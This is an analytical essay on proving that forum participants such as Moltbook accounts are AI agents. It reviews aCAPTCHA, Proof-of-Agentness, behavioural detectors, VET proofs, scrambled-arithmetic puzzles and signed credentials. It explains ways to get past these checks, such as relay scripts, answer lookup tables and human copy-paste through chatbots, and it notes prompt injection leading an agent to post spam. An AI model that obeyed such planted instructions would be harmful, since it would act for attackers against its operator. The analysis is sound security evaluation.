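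Agents that reCAPTCHA v3 had rejected got through once researchers gave them a browser with an established Google account. The check was responding to the browser's history, which an operator can give to a program. A test for agents has a similar weakness if a person can borrow or buy whatever it checks for.

### Three kinds of participant

aCAPTCHA relies on tasks that a language model can do quickly and a person can't. Xu and colleagues describe each participant by three capabilities, written as a vector ⟨x, r, s⟩ in which each entry is 0 or 1. Action (x) means being able to do something in the setting of the test, such as sending a web request. Reasoning (r) means understanding ordinary language, drawing inferences and planning. Memory (s) means keeping information from one round to the next.

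| Participant | Action | Reasoning | Memory | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, under the time limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Human |
| Program with fixed rules | 1 | 0 | 1 | Script |
| Program that only relays text to and from a language model | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | Script |
| Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | Agent |

In this scheme, a script is any program that lacks at least one of the capabilities, so scripts include more than programs that follow fixed rules. A script that gains the capabilities it lacked becomes an agent, however its programmer built it. Classifying programs by capability makes sense for a website, which can't inspect the software that connects to it.

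People have all three capabilities, so only speed separates them from agents. A capability counts only if the participant can use it within a time limit, τ, which the site sets well above the time an agent needs and well below the time a person needs.

The time limit also affects which programs count as agents. If a program's model takes 20 seconds to reason about a text and the limit is 15 seconds, the test gives the program 0 for reasoning and classifies it as a script. The same program could count as an agent the next day if its operator switched to a faster model.

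### Three rounds of reading against the clock

The researchers settled on reading dense technical prose as the task. They wanted one that fixed rules couldn't solve, that software could produce in bulk, and whose difficulty for people they could calculate. Heavy computation fails the first requirement because a script can do it without reasoning. General-knowledge questions fail the third because the time a person needs depends on what they know.

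A session with their prototype goes as follows:

1. The server picks one of 20 three-part narratives, on subjects such as biochemistry, cybersecurity or financial markets, and one of three questions for each part.
2. It sends the first part with its question and starts a clock.
3. The participant reads the text, works out an answer of at most 20 characters, and submits it over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use.
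4. The server subtracts an estimate of the network delay and checks the answer against a stored one. A wrong answer, or one that takes more than 15 seconds, ends the session.
5. The server sends the second part, which refers to the first only indirectly, for example as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". The participant must remember its earlier conclusion to follow the text.
6. The third part refers back to both earlier parts in the same way. A participant passes by answering all three questions correctly, with a limit of 120 seconds for the whole session.

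In one sample text, a laboratory report lists five enzymes that gave unusual readings. The report dismisses four of the readings for different reasons, such as a failure to recur or a fault in preparing the sample. Only PFK1's unusual reading persisted in three independent repeats. The report also includes an early, mistaken finding that pointed to a different enzyme, to mislead anyone who stops reading too soon. The question is which enzyme's deviation persisted, and the answer is "PFK1".

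This example may be easier for a script than the researchers intended. The question asks about an enzyme that "exhibited a deviation that persisted across multiple independent replicates", and the sentence about PFK1 uses most of the same words. A program could probably get it right by choosing the enzyme whose sentence best matched the question. The researchers call for synonyms and scattered clues in their guidelines to prevent this, and they acknowledge that poorly written narratives may let scripts pass.

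A script could also store the answers. The researchers count 540 possible sessions and argue that this variety makes it infeasible to work out answers in advance. But those sessions draw on only 180 questions (20 narratives, each with three parts and three questions per part), so anyone who collected the 180 answers could pass every session with a lookup table. A site would need many more questions, and the researchers do advise replacing narratives regularly.

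### How long a person would take

To show that people can't pass, Xu and colleagues added up the time needed to read the text, choose a response and type it:

minimum time = text length ÷ reading speed + decision time + answer length ÷ typing speed

The average part of a narrative is 682 tokens long. People silently read about 238 words a minute, or roughly 5 tokens a second. The shortest time for choosing a response is about 0.35 seconds. The longest answers have about 10 tokens, which people type at roughly 0.9 tokens a second. This gives

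682/5.0 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 = 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 148 seconds

for each round, or 444 seconds for all three. The limits are 15 seconds a round and 120 seconds in total.

The researchers call 148 seconds a strict lower bound because it leaves out time for thinking about the text or rereading it. But they calculated it for a text of average length, an average reader and the longest possible answer, so the true minimum is lower. The shortest text has 352 tokens, and their paper gives 300 words a minute (about 6.7 tokens a second) as the fastest reading speed with full comprehension. With those values and a one-token answer, the minimum falls to about 54 seconds.

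That is still more than three times the limit. In 15 seconds, an average reader who left time to type one token could read about 68 tokens, a tenth of the average text. People might sometimes find an answer by searching for a word instead of reading, but they would have to succeed three times in a row. The calculation is therefore good evidence that people can't pass unaided.

The paper reports a simulation of 500 attempts, with reading speeds and other values drawn at random from ranges based on earlier research. The median was about 250 seconds, but no real people were tested. The simulation shows how the estimate varies under those assumptions, but it can't confirm them. The paper acknowledges that a trial with real people would provide better evidence.

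### Twenty sessions with one agent

The trial tested one agent system, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, although the paper's introduction promises trials "across multiple LLM backends". The agent received the server's address and a plain-language description of the task, with no software written for the test. It took part in 20 sessions totaling 47 rounds, and its median time per round was 7.1 seconds.

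That is about 21 times faster than the 148 seconds estimated for a person. The researchers' model had predicted a factor of more than 100, but it included only the time to read the text and generate a short answer, and a working agent evidently spends time on other things as well.

They concluded that an agent completes the test "reliably and with substantial timing margin". The agent stayed within 15 seconds in 18 of the 20 sessions (90%), but this figure does not measure whether its answers were correct.

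If every session had run to the end, there would have been 60 rounds, so 13 are missing. According to the paper, some sessions ended early because of wrong answers. A session loses two rounds if it ends in the first and one if it ends in the second, so between seven and 13 sessions must have ended early. The agent therefore passed at most 13 of the 20 sessions (65%), and fewer if it also gave wrong answers in any third rounds.

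Even the 90% may be too high as a measure of speed, because an agent whose session ended after one round had only one chance to run out of time.

It is unclear why the agent made so many mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the narratives and their answers, so some of the stored answers may have been wrong or the questions ambiguous. The server accepted only answers that matched the stored text, so it could have rejected a correct name written in a different form. Better questions might prevent many of these mistakes. The trial shows that an agent can answer quickly enough, but not that a genuine agent will usually get in.

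### What the proof assumes

The paper includes a theorem on soundness, the property that the test rejects participants who aren't agents. The theorem assumes that anyone who lacks one of the three capabilities has at most a small probability, ε, of solving the challenge in time, and the conclusion is that such a participant has at most probability ε of passing. Passing the test means solving the challenge in time, so the conclusion only restates the assumption.

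Security proofs often depend on unproven assumptions, but usually these concern a separate problem that many people have tried and failed to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. aCAPTCHA's assumption is about aCAPTCHA itself, so the evidence for it would have to come from people and scripts trying to pass, and the trial included neither. The paper states that scripts "are excluded by architectural construction", meaning that they fail because the researchers define them as lacking something the test requires.

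This definition may exclude little, because even a program that just relays text to a language model could meet it. The researchers criticise earlier tests because a program that only forwards each challenge to a model would pass them all. They argue that such a program would fail aCAPTCHA because it can't act. But a program that takes any test over the internet must already be able to receive a question and send back an answer. To pass aCAPTCHA, it would only have to include the earlier rounds each time it called the model, then send the model's answers to the right address. A programmer could add this in a few lines of code.

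The program would then be an agent by the paper's definition, but not in the usual sense, because all its actions would be fixed in advance. Passing the test can show at most that a language model answered the questions.

Under the second theorem, on completeness, a genuine agent passes with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for mistakes and delays. Any test meets this condition if δ is large enough. In the trial, the agent failed at least seven of the 20 sessions, so the best estimate of δ is at least 35%.

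### Passing the test and posting afterwards

A person can pose as an agent by having a real agent take the test, then writing every post by hand and submitting it with the account's API key. The test works as designed in this case, since an agent did answer in time, but the result doesn't show who writes the posts.

Xu and colleagues consider people who use a language model to help them pass the test. They argue that any human step would take too long, so to finish in time, the model would have to handle the whole test itself, "which by definition makes it an agent".

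The first part of this reply is doubtful because their calculation assumes that the person reads the text, which someone who pastes it into a chatbot doesn't need to do. In a later experiment with longer texts, each of eight models took a median of between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds to answer a question. That would leave a person roughly 9 to 13 seconds in each round to copy the text across and the answer back. A practised person might manage this, but the researchers did not test it.

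The second part is true by the paper's definition, but if whatever finishes in time is an agent, the test identifies only the software that answered and nothing else about the account. The paper lists a person who passes with the help of external tools as a possible attacker and acknowledges that such an attacker "cannot be excluded by construction". It also describes aCAPTCHA as one layer among several and notes that passing it doesn't establish a lasting identity.

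They expect the test to get stronger as models become faster, because human reading speed won't change. That is right for people working unaided, but faster models also give a person more time to copy and paste, and cheaper ones make it easier to hire an agent to take the test. The fee-charging services that Ousat and colleagues studied show that a market can develop for passing tests on someone else's behalf.

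On Moltbook, the test would have forced impostors who registered by hand to find a model to answer the questions. Operators who were already running agents could have passed without changing what they did.

### Testing more often

A site could reduce the gap by testing participants at random intervals or before every post. An operator who wanted to type posts by hand would have to keep an agent available to take the tests, though a program could send each test to it automatically. Running the agent would make posting cost a little more, but the tests would still not show whether a person or an agent wrote the post.

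The test would place the same burden on honest agents. At the trial's median speed, three rounds take about 21 seconds. The three texts total about 2,000 tokens, but an agent like Corvus would use more than 76,000 tokens over three calls because each call repeats the agent's fixed instructions. The model's provider may charge less for text it has recently processed, but the test could still cost far more than the post.

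An agent that passes each test 65% of the time has only a 1.3% chance of passing ten in a row, so the site would have to allow retries, which also help scripts. Operators with small or slow models would suffer most. The researchers acknowledge that a strict time limit may shut out their legitimate agents, while a looser one gives people more time.

They also suggest that agents could test each other. Each agent would write a new challenge for a stranger, then time and check the reply. This would remove the need for a central collection of questions, but each agent would have to trust an answer its own model had just worked out. It would also have to read a long text from an unknown sender, which would expose it to prompt injection.

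### A later test without a time limit

In October, Xu and Li (2026), who also co-wrote aCAPTCHA, published a different proposal, *Proof-of-Agentness*. It aims to protect websites from scripts that can submit junk at almost no cost, rather than to keep people out as aCAPTCHA does, so it requires only evidence that a language model took part in an interaction. A person who answers with a chatbot meets this requirement, so the proposal avoids aCAPTCHA's problem with people who get help.

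The new test has a single round. The server keeps 40 private report templates and fills one in with random names and values. Because it knows those values, it can calculate the correct answer. In one example, the participant reads a 624-word laboratory report, with measurements for six substances scattered among irrelevant numbers, and must say which of two substances had the higher value on a particular measure. A script can't rely on stored answers because the values change each time. But someone who collected enough reports could work out the templates and write rules for them, so the site has to keep the templates secret and replace them from time to time.

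The evidence is better than for aCAPTCHA. Eight models each answered the same 100 questions and got 772 of the 800 answers right, or 96.5%. A simple script that looked for names and values close to words from the question scored 21%, and another that used fixed patterns scored 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per question, and the server needed about a third of a millisecond to create and check each question.

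The better script answered 21% of questions correctly, which is too high for a test with one question. A site could require three correct answers in a row, as aCAPTCHA does. If errors are independent, the models would then pass about 90% of the time and the better script about 0.9%. But the least accurate model, which got 85% of single questions right, would pass only 61% of the time. The better script took about 3 milliseconds per question, so it could make the roughly one hundred attempts it would need unless the site limited retries. Both scripts were also simple, and a determined attacker would probably write a better one.

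Without a time limit, the test can't show that a model took part, because a person could read the report instead. At 238 words a minute, the median report of about 820 words takes less than three and a half minutes to read. This weakness matters little for junk submissions, since nobody would spend that long on each one, but it matters more on Moltbook, where an impostor might need to get in only once.

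Xu and Li acknowledge that a client may use a model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards, which spreads the tokens used on the test over many actions. If a site tests once every hundred posts, for example, the test takes an average of about 16 tokens a post. They recommend setting the frequency of tests together with the permissions that each pass grants, but they leave the right balance for later study.

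### Watching behaviour instead of setting a test

A website can also watch what participants do throughout a visit instead of relying on a single moment. Xu and Li tried this on a copy of a shopping site with 12 people, six kinds of scripted bot and three kinds of agent. They recorded 720 visits and trained four classification programs on 40 features, such as clicks, scrolling and pauses. The programs averaged 95.8% accuracy, and the best one made no mistakes in 600 visits.

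This result comes from a limited test. The programs classified visits for a shopping task that was not in their training data, but they had trained on the same bots and agents. The test visits also came from only four people. Two of the programs mistook about 13% of the bot visits for agents, and an unfamiliar bot designed to imitate an agent might pass as one more often. The researchers call for a larger study.

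*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) also treats agents as a third category beside people and ordinary bots. It describes agents as typically pausing while the model runs, then acting. The detectors it tested sorted visitors only into people and bots, and the most nuanced of them misclassified about a third of agents as people. Another detector caught every agent, but it relied on side effects such as missing scroll events, which an agent's developer could change.

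These methods depend on visitors using a web page. Moltbook's agents usually post by sending requests directly to its server, so there are no mouse movements or scrolling to observe. When Xu and Li trained the programs, they had to leave out their one bot that worked this way. Even where these methods work, they identify what operates the browser, not who wrote the text.

### Attaching proof to every output

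An earlier proposal, *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to covering the posts themselves. It addresses the risk that whoever controls the computer on which an agent runs can replace the agent's words. It cites cases from before Moltbook in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

In this system, the operator first publishes a document that specifies the agent's configuration and the kinds of proof it will provide. Each output then comes with evidence that it resulted from that configuration. For an agent that uses a company's model over the internet, the evidence can be a notarised record of the encrypted exchange with the company's server. The operator can hide parts of the record, such as passwords or private instructions. A call with proof usually took less than three times as long as one without it.

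On a forum, an operator who typed a post by hand would have no valid proof to attach to it. This would close the gap that aCAPTCHA leaves open, because the forum would check every post instead of only checking newcomers. But every operator would have to set up the system, whereas any site can give a stranger a reading test. A forum that required these proofs would probably exclude most of the agents that now post on Moltbook.

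Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the operator could still delay or suppress the agent's outputs, or choose which ones to release. An operator could run the agent fifty times and publish the one post that praises a product. If the published configuration lets the agent take messages from its operator, as OpenClaw agents do, the operator could also ask it to repeat a sentence word for word. The proof would then correctly show that the model produced the sentence, even though a person wrote it.

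## Puzzles and signed credentials in use, and what each confirms

Moltbook began using a simpler test in February 2026, a month before Xu and colleagues proposed theirs. When an agent submits a post or comment, the server can reply with an arithmetic problem, and the text stays hidden until the agent solves it. The problem is a sentence or two about lobsters, with random capitals and punctuation scattered through the words.

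*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reproduces the instructions that the Columbia researchers gave their agents for these puzzles. The server's reply contains the scrambled text and a verification code. The agent must find two numbers in the text, add, subtract, multiply or divide them, and send back the code and the answer, to two decimal places, within five minutes. According to the instructions, Moltbook suspends an account after ten failures.

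Those limits date from the spring of 2026, and Moltbook can change them at any time. The instructions don't specify whether the ten failures must be consecutive, which matters a lot for a busy agent. The Columbia checklist called for each agent to comment on three posts per session, or about 1,200 posts over 400 sessions. If every comment triggered a puzzle and the agent solved 99% of them, it would fail about 12 times in a week. It would probably lose its account if Moltbook counted every failure, but it would almost never fail ten times in a row.

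### A sum that people can do

A person can easily solve such a problem in five minutes. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, 30 words take about 8 seconds. Even if the scrambling made reading ten times slower, reading them would take 76 seconds, leaving more than three and a half minutes to multiply two small numbers. By contrast, aCAPTCHA allows 15 seconds for a text of several hundred words.

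People can also get help by pasting the puzzle into a chatbot or writing a short program that sends it to a model. Some of the software for using Moltbook works equally well for people and agents. Docs.rs' *moltbook-cli 0.7.12* contains the code of a public command-line program that displays the puzzle and the command for answering it, with a blank for the solution. Either an agent or a person running the program can fill in the blank.

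The puzzle may be harder for some agents than for the people it was meant to keep out. According to the PyPI page for *moltbook-verify*, a program that answers the puzzles automatically, people solve them in seconds while small language models fail. The program's developer has an interest in stressing that agents need help, but the claim is plausible because unusual spelling and punctuation can confuse a small model.

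Eudaemon_0 was among the accounts that failed, and Moltbook briefly suspended it, even though the speed of its comments makes it one of the forum's most clearly automated accounts. Lewis points out that a security design eudaemon_0 recommended to other agents would have prevented them from answering the puzzle. A helper agent without access to passwords reads the forum and passes only structured summaries to the main agent. The main agent never sees instructions from the forum, which protects it from prompt injection but also keeps it from seeing the puzzle. Lewis doesn't establish that eudaemon_0 was using this design when it failed, but the example shows how an agent can fail a puzzle because its operator is careful about what it reads.

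As with aCAPTCHA, a correct answer doesn't show who wrote the post. The server sends the problem after receiving the text, and the answer doesn't depend on the text.

The puzzle also affects what researchers can see. When one of the Columbia agents failed a puzzle or ran out of time, its post stayed hidden from other users, so the agent's logs could show more activity than the forum did. An archive of public posts also leaves out agents that keep failing. If small models fail most often, archives that begin after February under-represent the agents that run on them.

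### Other puzzles for agents

Programmers have published several puzzles of their own, five of which Xu and colleagues reviewed. Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate web browsers, has another and gives an API key to any agent that solves it.

| Puzzle | Task | What a fixed program would need |
|---|---|---|
| ClawCha | Compute a hash or decode base64 text | A standard function |
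| HumanProof | List prime numbers and return data in a set format | A loop and a template |
| CaptchAI | Find an input whose hash meets a condition, within a time limit | Repeated guessing |
| MoltCaptcha | Write text with a set length and a set total of character codes | Trial and error with letters |
| Agent Captcha | Follow written instructions for transforming data | A way to pick out the instructions |
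| Browser Use | Solve an arithmetic problem in scrambled text | A way to unscramble number words |

A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, and base64 encodes data as ordinary characters. Computers have done both for decades without language models. Xu and colleagues object that a ten-line script could solve each of the five puzzles they reviewed, so passing shows only that the participant is automated.

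The objection is right about the first three puzzles. A language model can't reliably compute a hash by itself, so a sensible agent would run a small program to do it. These puzzles therefore test whether the participant can run a program, which any script can do. People can do this too, so unless the time limit is very short, passing doesn't even show that the participant is automated.

A script can pass MoltCaptcha, although it looks more like a test of language because the participant has to write something. The text must have a set length, and its character codes must add up to a set total. Computers store "A" as 65 and "B" as 66, for example, so "AB" has a total of 131. A script can change letters until the length and the total are both right. To stop this, the site would also have to judge whether the text made sense, which is much harder than checking a sum.

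Agent Captcha comes closest to testing for an agent, since the participant has to understand instructions in ordinary English before carrying them out. But the operations are fixed, and Xu and colleagues argue that a script that recognises the wording of the instructions could pass. They also criticise most of the five projects because a program that only forwards each question to a language model would pass, though aCAPTCHA has much the same weakness.

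Daily.dev's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes Browser Use's scrambled arithmetic as impractical for people, though Moltbook's similar puzzles suggest that the difficulty depends on the time limit. A person getting through matters less for Browser Use, because they would receive only a free account for software they would need a program to use. The company also promises a business account to the first agent that finds an efficient general solution to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Such a solution would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in mathematics, so the offer is probably meant to attract attention.

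Agents can also use such puzzles on each other. MoltCaptcha, a skill on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for OpenClaw, is described there as a way to "prove the responder is an AI agent, not a human". ClawHub's own review advises users to treat the results as playful or advisory, not as proof of identity, and warns that they might trust a participant too much for passing or too little for failing. The review covers the skill's files and not a run of the puzzle, but the files are enough to show that the claim in the description is too strong.

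### Keys, cards and signatures

Credentials identify a participant by something it holds rather than by how well it solves problems. The simplest is the API key, which the holder sends with each request. OAuth, a standard for limited access, lets people authorise software to use an account without giving it their password. A server issues the software a token that specifies what it may do. In both cases, the receiving site can confirm that the sender has the right string.

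Several newer systems use signatures instead. The sender signs a message with a private key, which stays secret. The receiver uses the sender's public key, which anyone may see, to check that the signature matches the message.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol from Google for communication between agents from different companies. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that lists what it can do and what kinds of task it accepts. The operator publishes the card on a website, and the site's security certificate confirms which domain it came from. The operator can also sign the card to show that nobody has changed it since. Neither the certificate nor the signature confirms that the card's claims are true. According to Xu and colleagues, a person or a script could publish a card that claimed full reasoning abilities, and the protocol would not require proof.

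Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signing web requests. The operator's software signs selected parts of each request, such as the destination address and the time, and the receiving site checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. The site can then recognise a particular company's agent and treat it differently from a program that has copied its name. Without a signature, a program usually identifies itself through the user-agent header, a line of text that its programmer can set to anything.

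Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It builds on Web Bot Auth and adds information for merchants. A merchant can use it to recognise a registered agent, link the agent to a customer and control how the payment proceeds. This protects the merchant against an unknown program that claims to be shopping for someone. The merchant still doesn't learn whether a model or the customer chose the product, but if the customer authorised the purchase, the merchant has little reason to care.

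Google has extended reCAPTCHA to agents. The service first uses Web Bot Auth signatures and user-agent headers to decide whether a visitor is an agent. It then estimates the visitor's intent, trying, for example, to distinguish a personal assistant from a group of programs buying up tickets. The second step can be useful even when the first is wrong. But as Xu and colleagues point out, the first step relies on what visitors declare about themselves. It therefore counts a script with the expected signals as an agent and may miss an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser.

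Verifiable credentials could in principle confirm more, since they let a trusted organisation sign a statement about whoever holds a key. An inspector could examine an operator's software and certify that the key belongs to an agent. Sites would then have to trust the inspector's judgement and trust the operator to use the key only for the agent, because the operator could later sign a human-written post with the same key.

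### One advertisement from three senders

Suppose a company registers its public key with a job market and wants to advertise for someone to photograph a shop. An employee could type the advertisement and submit it. A script could copy it from a spreadsheet at a scheduled time. Or an agent working on a report could find that it needs a photograph and write the advertisement itself.

In each case, the same piece of company software prepares the request and signs it:

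signature = Sign(private key, request)

The job market then runs a check:

Verify(public key, request, signature) = valid or invalid

All three requests pass verification. The formulas use only the key, the request and the signature, and none of these shows what wrote the request. With Ed25519, a widely used signature method, the same key and message always produce the same signature. If the employee, the script and the agent sent identical text in the same second, the market would receive three identical signatures.

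Signatures would still have limited the damage from Moltbook's exposed database, where strangers could read every agent's secret key. A site that checks signatures needs to store only public keys, which a thief can't use to sign anything. Signatures wouldn't have prevented all the damage, because strangers could also write to the database and might have replaced an operator's public key with their own.

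### Moltbook's terms under Meta

In March 2026, days after Meta bought Moltbook, the forum replaced its short set of rules with formal terms of service. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that the main change is that users now agree to be solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. Under the earlier rules, according to DigitalToday, agents were responsible for their own posts. The new terms also deny agents any legal standing.

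The new terms set a minimum age of 13 and include a warning that Moltbook doesn't guarantee the reliability of what agents write. One user reported on X on 17 March that Moltbook had also cancelled every API key, and that operators had to accept the terms and go through human verification to get a new one. If so, Moltbook used the change of ownership to make everybody who wanted to keep posting agree to the terms.

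The terms clearly hold the operator responsible but don't make the operator easier to find. DigitalToday reported that people could still sign up only with an X account, which need not carry a real name. Moltbook uses the same accounts to enforce its policy of one agent per person. The Columbia team had thirteen agents on the forum at once. Their paper mentions, but doesn't investigate, online reports that some agents had created other agents able to pass the ownership check.

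It may be unfair to hold operators responsible when their agents act on someone else's instructions. If a planted post tricks an agent into publishing spam, the terms make the agent's operator responsible, while whoever planted the post may be impossible to trace. This gives operators a reason to secure their agents but does not deter attackers.

The terms are an agreement between Moltbook and its users, so they mainly help Moltbook refuse responsibility and close accounts. Anyone defamed or defrauded by an agent would still have to find its operator and sue under ordinary law.

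### When it is enough to find the operator

For many purposes, a platform only needs to find someone who will take responsibility for a post, and doesn't need to know whether an agent typed it. Workers who haven't been paid need a person or company to claim the money from. A moderator who finds that an agent is leaking passwords needs someone who can switch it off. An operator can meet both needs whether the text came from a person, a script or an agent.

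With this approach, the platform also doesn't have to decide how much prompting turns an agent's post into a person's, a question no puzzle can settle. The operator is responsible for a post whether they dictated it word for word or the agent wrote it overnight from standing instructions.

An incident on Wikipedia shows why who operates an account can matter more than whether it is a person or a bot. Lewis describes an agent called Tom that wrote articles on the site until Wikipedia blocked it from editing. Tom admitted to being a bot, so nobody had to test for that. According to a blog post in Tom's name, the editors who wrote to it asked about Tom rather than its edits: "Is there a human behind this, and if so, who are they?" Knowing that Tom was a bot still mattered, because Wikipedia's policy on bots affected whether it could edit at all.

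Knowing the operator would also help with spam, because a platform could then limit each operator's total activity, not just each account's. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that when he tested Moltbook, he could register a million agents in minutes.

Xu and colleagues argue that identity protocols don't suit networks where operators create and dismiss agents on demand. This is a good argument against registering every agent separately, but a weaker one against registering operators, since a company could register one key and use it to vouch for any number of short-lived agents.

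Privacy is a more serious problem. An X account is not enough to identify an operator who wants to hide, but a site that collected passports would shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous. It would also have to protect the documents, and Moltbook exposed about 35,000 email addresses to the public in its first week. A separate company, such as a bank or a card processor, could check the operator's name and disclose it only in response to a legal demand. Other users would see a pseudonym, but someone with a valid claim could still find out whom to sue.

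Even then, some operators would pay other people to register for them. A platform can discourage this by holding a deposit or by closing all the accounts linked to a name. That may be enough protection for a market where jobs pay a few dollars, but a job that sends a worker to somebody's home needs a more careful check of who is requesting it.

### Research and "agent-only" claims

If researchers studying how agents behave knew each account's operator, they could group accounts by operator and avoid counting one person's forty agents as forty independent opinions. They would still not know whether a model wrote the posts, because a named operator can type them.

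Cha and Kim show how to write about Moltbook without that knowledge. The busiest author in their data published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes, and 13.1% of authors were active on all 15 days. They took this as a sign of substantial automation but drew no conclusions about differences between people and machines.

They suggest checking whether each account keeps a consistent style over time. This could reveal accounts that had changed hands or switched to another model, although a person who writes every post can have a consistent style too. They consider the lack of a human forum for comparison a more important omission. If people on Reddit discuss AI news in the same patterns, those patterns aren't unique to agents, even if every account on Moltbook belongs to one.

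Lewis instead studied three accounts whose timing made it very unlikely that people were typing. She excluded JiroWatanabe, an account with several philosophical papers on a site that imitates a scientific archive, because there were too few posts to judge where they came from. The accounts replying to JiroWatanabe could have been other agents, copies of the same one, or people pretending. Selecting accounts by their timing gives much better evidence about those accounts than the forum's label does, but the chosen accounts are unusually active and may not resemble the rest.

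Researchers who need to be certain that every participant is an agent can run all the participants themselves. Xu and colleagues note that in closed systems such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, the operator creates every agent, so there is nobody to verify. The Columbia researchers put their agents on Moltbook because closed simulations lack the independent participants of a live site. They knew what their own thirteen agents were, but not what was replying to them. A forum where agents' operators agreed to record every prompt and model response could offer some certainty along with some independent participants, if enough operators were willing to join.

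A site that advertises itself as "agent-only" has a similar problem, because it claims that its participants are agents. Moltbook could identify every operator and hold each one responsible, and still be full of posts that people had typed. Readers who came to see how agents talk to each other would then be reading people's posts. Likewise, a vote that a site presents as the opinion of agents could reflect the opinion of people, and a company that buys Moltbook's posts as examples of machine-written text could get human writing.

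The claim that a site's users are agents has no settled meaning. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Fortune that there is "definitely no definition for an authentic AI". If an agent publishes its operator's words unchanged, an agent has taken part, but few readers would count the result as an agent's post. A site could avoid this difficulty by describing its checks instead of its members. Moltbook, for example, could truthfully say that it asks for the answer to a scrambled sum before it displays a post, and that X accounts have claimed some of its agents.
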